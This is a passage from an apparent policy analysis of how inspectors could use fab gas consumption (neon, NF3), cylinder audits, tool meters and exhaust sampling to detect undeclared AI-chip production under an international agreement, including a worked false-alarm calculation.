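If the lines were inside a declared fab with 40,000 wafer starts a month, the smaller one would raise the site's gas use by about 5 percent and the larger one by 25 percent, assuming their wafers need as much gas as the declared ones. If inspectors can account for the site's gas with a standard error of 3 percent, the smallest line they could detect with the same test as before is 2,400 wafer starts a month using one year of data, or about 1,100 using five years if the errors are random.

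This is a large improvement on the national totals, due entirely to comparing the line with one factory instead of a whole country. However, inspectors must draw the factory's boundary correctly. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. The two work as one fab in production, but the US government restricts exports to only one of them, so the other can import tools that its neighbour cannot.

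Gas would be even easier to share than tools, though Patel and colleagues don't discuss it. A pipe or a forklift could take it from the unrestricted building to its neighbour, and the supplier's invoices would list only the first building. Patel and colleagues also report that Pengjin, a chip startup free to import most equipment, was building across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic. Neighbouring companies like these could share a gas plant without any unusual deliveries.

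A bridge can also reduce the extra gas use. Suppose the declared building starts 40,000 simple wafers a month, each needing 40 DUV exposures, and secretly sends 2,000 of them next door for 34 more exposures each. The number of wafer starts still matches the declaration. At 0.1 litres per exposure, the extra neon is 82,000 litres a year, about 4 percent of the 1.9 million litres that the declared work uses. A separate line making the same 2,000 wafers from start to finish would have added 178,000 litres. An agreement should therefore treat buildings that share a bridge, a gas supply or a warehouse as one site and count their gas together.

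### Under-reported output

A fab could also declare all its machines but only some of its chips. If it runs 42,000 wafers a month and reports 40,000, its NF3 use per reported wafer is 5 percent higher than its actual use per wafer. A change of product could easily hide that difference. Comparing the fab with its own past doesn't help if it has under-reported from the beginning, because the ratio never changes.

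Inspectors could avoid this problem by measuring the gas used per wafer themselves. They would watch the fab process a few hundred wafers of each main product, record the gas used, and divide the year's deliveries by the measured ratio to estimate its output. The operator might run a wasteful recipe during the test to inflate the ratio, so the inspectors would need to compare the recipe with the tools' earlier settings.

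Gas use can't reveal a falsely reported yield. Suppose a declared line with 10,000 wafer starts a month reports that 30 percent of its AI chips work, when 50 percent do. It reports 18 good chips per wafer and makes 30. The 12 unreported chips per wafer add up to 1.4 million a year, as many as the larger hidden line makes at the lowest yield, and the declared line uses no extra neon or NF3 to make them. Only a count of finished chips would catch this, so Article VI of the draft treaty sensibly extends monitoring to testing and packaging. Baker also proposes watching every exit from a fab for undeclared shipments.

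### What an anomaly justifies

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that it is hard to catch violations without setting off false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 sites, two of which are cheating, using a gas check that flags 80 percent of cheating sites and 5 percent of honest ones. On average, the check will flag 1.6 cheating sites and 9.9 honest ones, so a flagged site has only a 14 percent chance of cheating.

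The inspectors then ask each flagged site for an explanation backed by records. Suppose 70 percent of violators and 10 percent of honest sites fail to provide one. The inspectors visit the sites that failed. Suppose they find hard evidence at 90 percent of the violators they visit and mistakenly think they have found it at 2 percent of the honest sites.

| After this step | Violators remaining | Honest sites remaining | Chance that a remaining site is a violator |
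|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Gas use looks abnormal | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| Operator cannot explain it | 1.1 | 1.0 | 53% |
| Visit finds evidence | 1.0 | 0.02 | 98% |

An inspectorate that accused every flagged site would be wrong about six times out of seven and would soon lose credibility. Asking 11 or 12 sites for records takes little effort, and visiting about two is reasonable even though one of them is probably compliant. The percentages are illustrative, and the steps may not be independent, because a fab with a very unusual process could look suspicious at every stage.

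A second source of evidence changes the odds substantially. If intelligence had already put the chance that a site was cheating at 30 percent, the same gas anomaly would raise it to 87 percent. Waiting for repeated anomalies also reduces false suspicions. With a 5 percent error rate, 45 of the 198 honest sites would trigger at least one alarm in five years, but if inspectors acted only after three alarms, they would expect to wrongly suspect fewer than one honest site. They would still catch nearly all the violators, though at least two years late.

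Inspection rules have to allow for weak evidence. According to Baker, the IAEA's special inspections were politically difficult and rare because they required credible evidence of a violation. Later agreements lowered that standard. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If that rule covers inspections, either country could block one on its own territory and easily excuse doing so when the suspicion is only 14 percent. The right to request gas records should therefore not depend on a vote.

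### Cylinders, meters and exhaust

On site, inspectors would have three separate records of the same gas. Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in their proposed fab inspections, and a gas audit could start with the cylinders. Each cylinder has a serial number, and the weight it loses between arriving and leaving is the gas the site has used. Inspectors can weigh a sample of cylinders, which takes far less expertise than judging whether a lithography tool is making the declared product.

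The second record is each tool's log of its gas flow. The third comes from sampling the exhaust ducts, preferably before abatement, where the gas is most concentrated and the measurement doesn't depend on the operator's claims about how much gas is destroyed.

Suppose the fab with 40,000 declared starts also has the larger hidden line, and both use 100 grams of NF3 per wafer. Cylinder records show 60 tonnes used in a year, 12 more than the meters on the declared tools measure. If the operator buys those 12 tonnes off the books, the cylinder records and meters agree, but the hidden line still releases fluorinated gas into a duct. If that duct serves a room that the operator has declared empty, even a trace would be strong evidence, and the inspectors would not need to estimate how much gas passed through it.

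| What inspectors can see | Smallest hidden line likely to stand out | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| China's NF3 emissions, from the air | Millions of wafer starts a month | No effort needed |
| China's neon use, known to 1% | 10,000–41,000 | Recycle neon |
| One fab's cylinder records and meters | About 2,400 in one year, 1,100 in five | Bring in unrecorded gas |
| Exhaust from a room declared empty | Any line that is running | Stop the tools before the visit, or pipe the exhaust elsewhere |

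Chipmakers would object to sharing second-by-second flow logs, which reveal much of a recipe. Monthly totals for each tool would be enough for the balance and reveal much less. The detailed logs could stay in sealed storage at the fab, and inspectors would open them only if the totals did not match.

After finding an undeclared fab, inspectors could still use gas records to estimate how many chips it had already made. Serial numbers on the fab's gas cylinders would lead them to the supplier and its delivery history. If the fab had received 30 tonnes of NF3 since it opened, and its meters showed that it used 100 grams per wafer, it had processed about 300,000 wafers. At 12 to 42 good chips per wafer, inspectors would have to look for 3.6 to 12.6 million AI chips.
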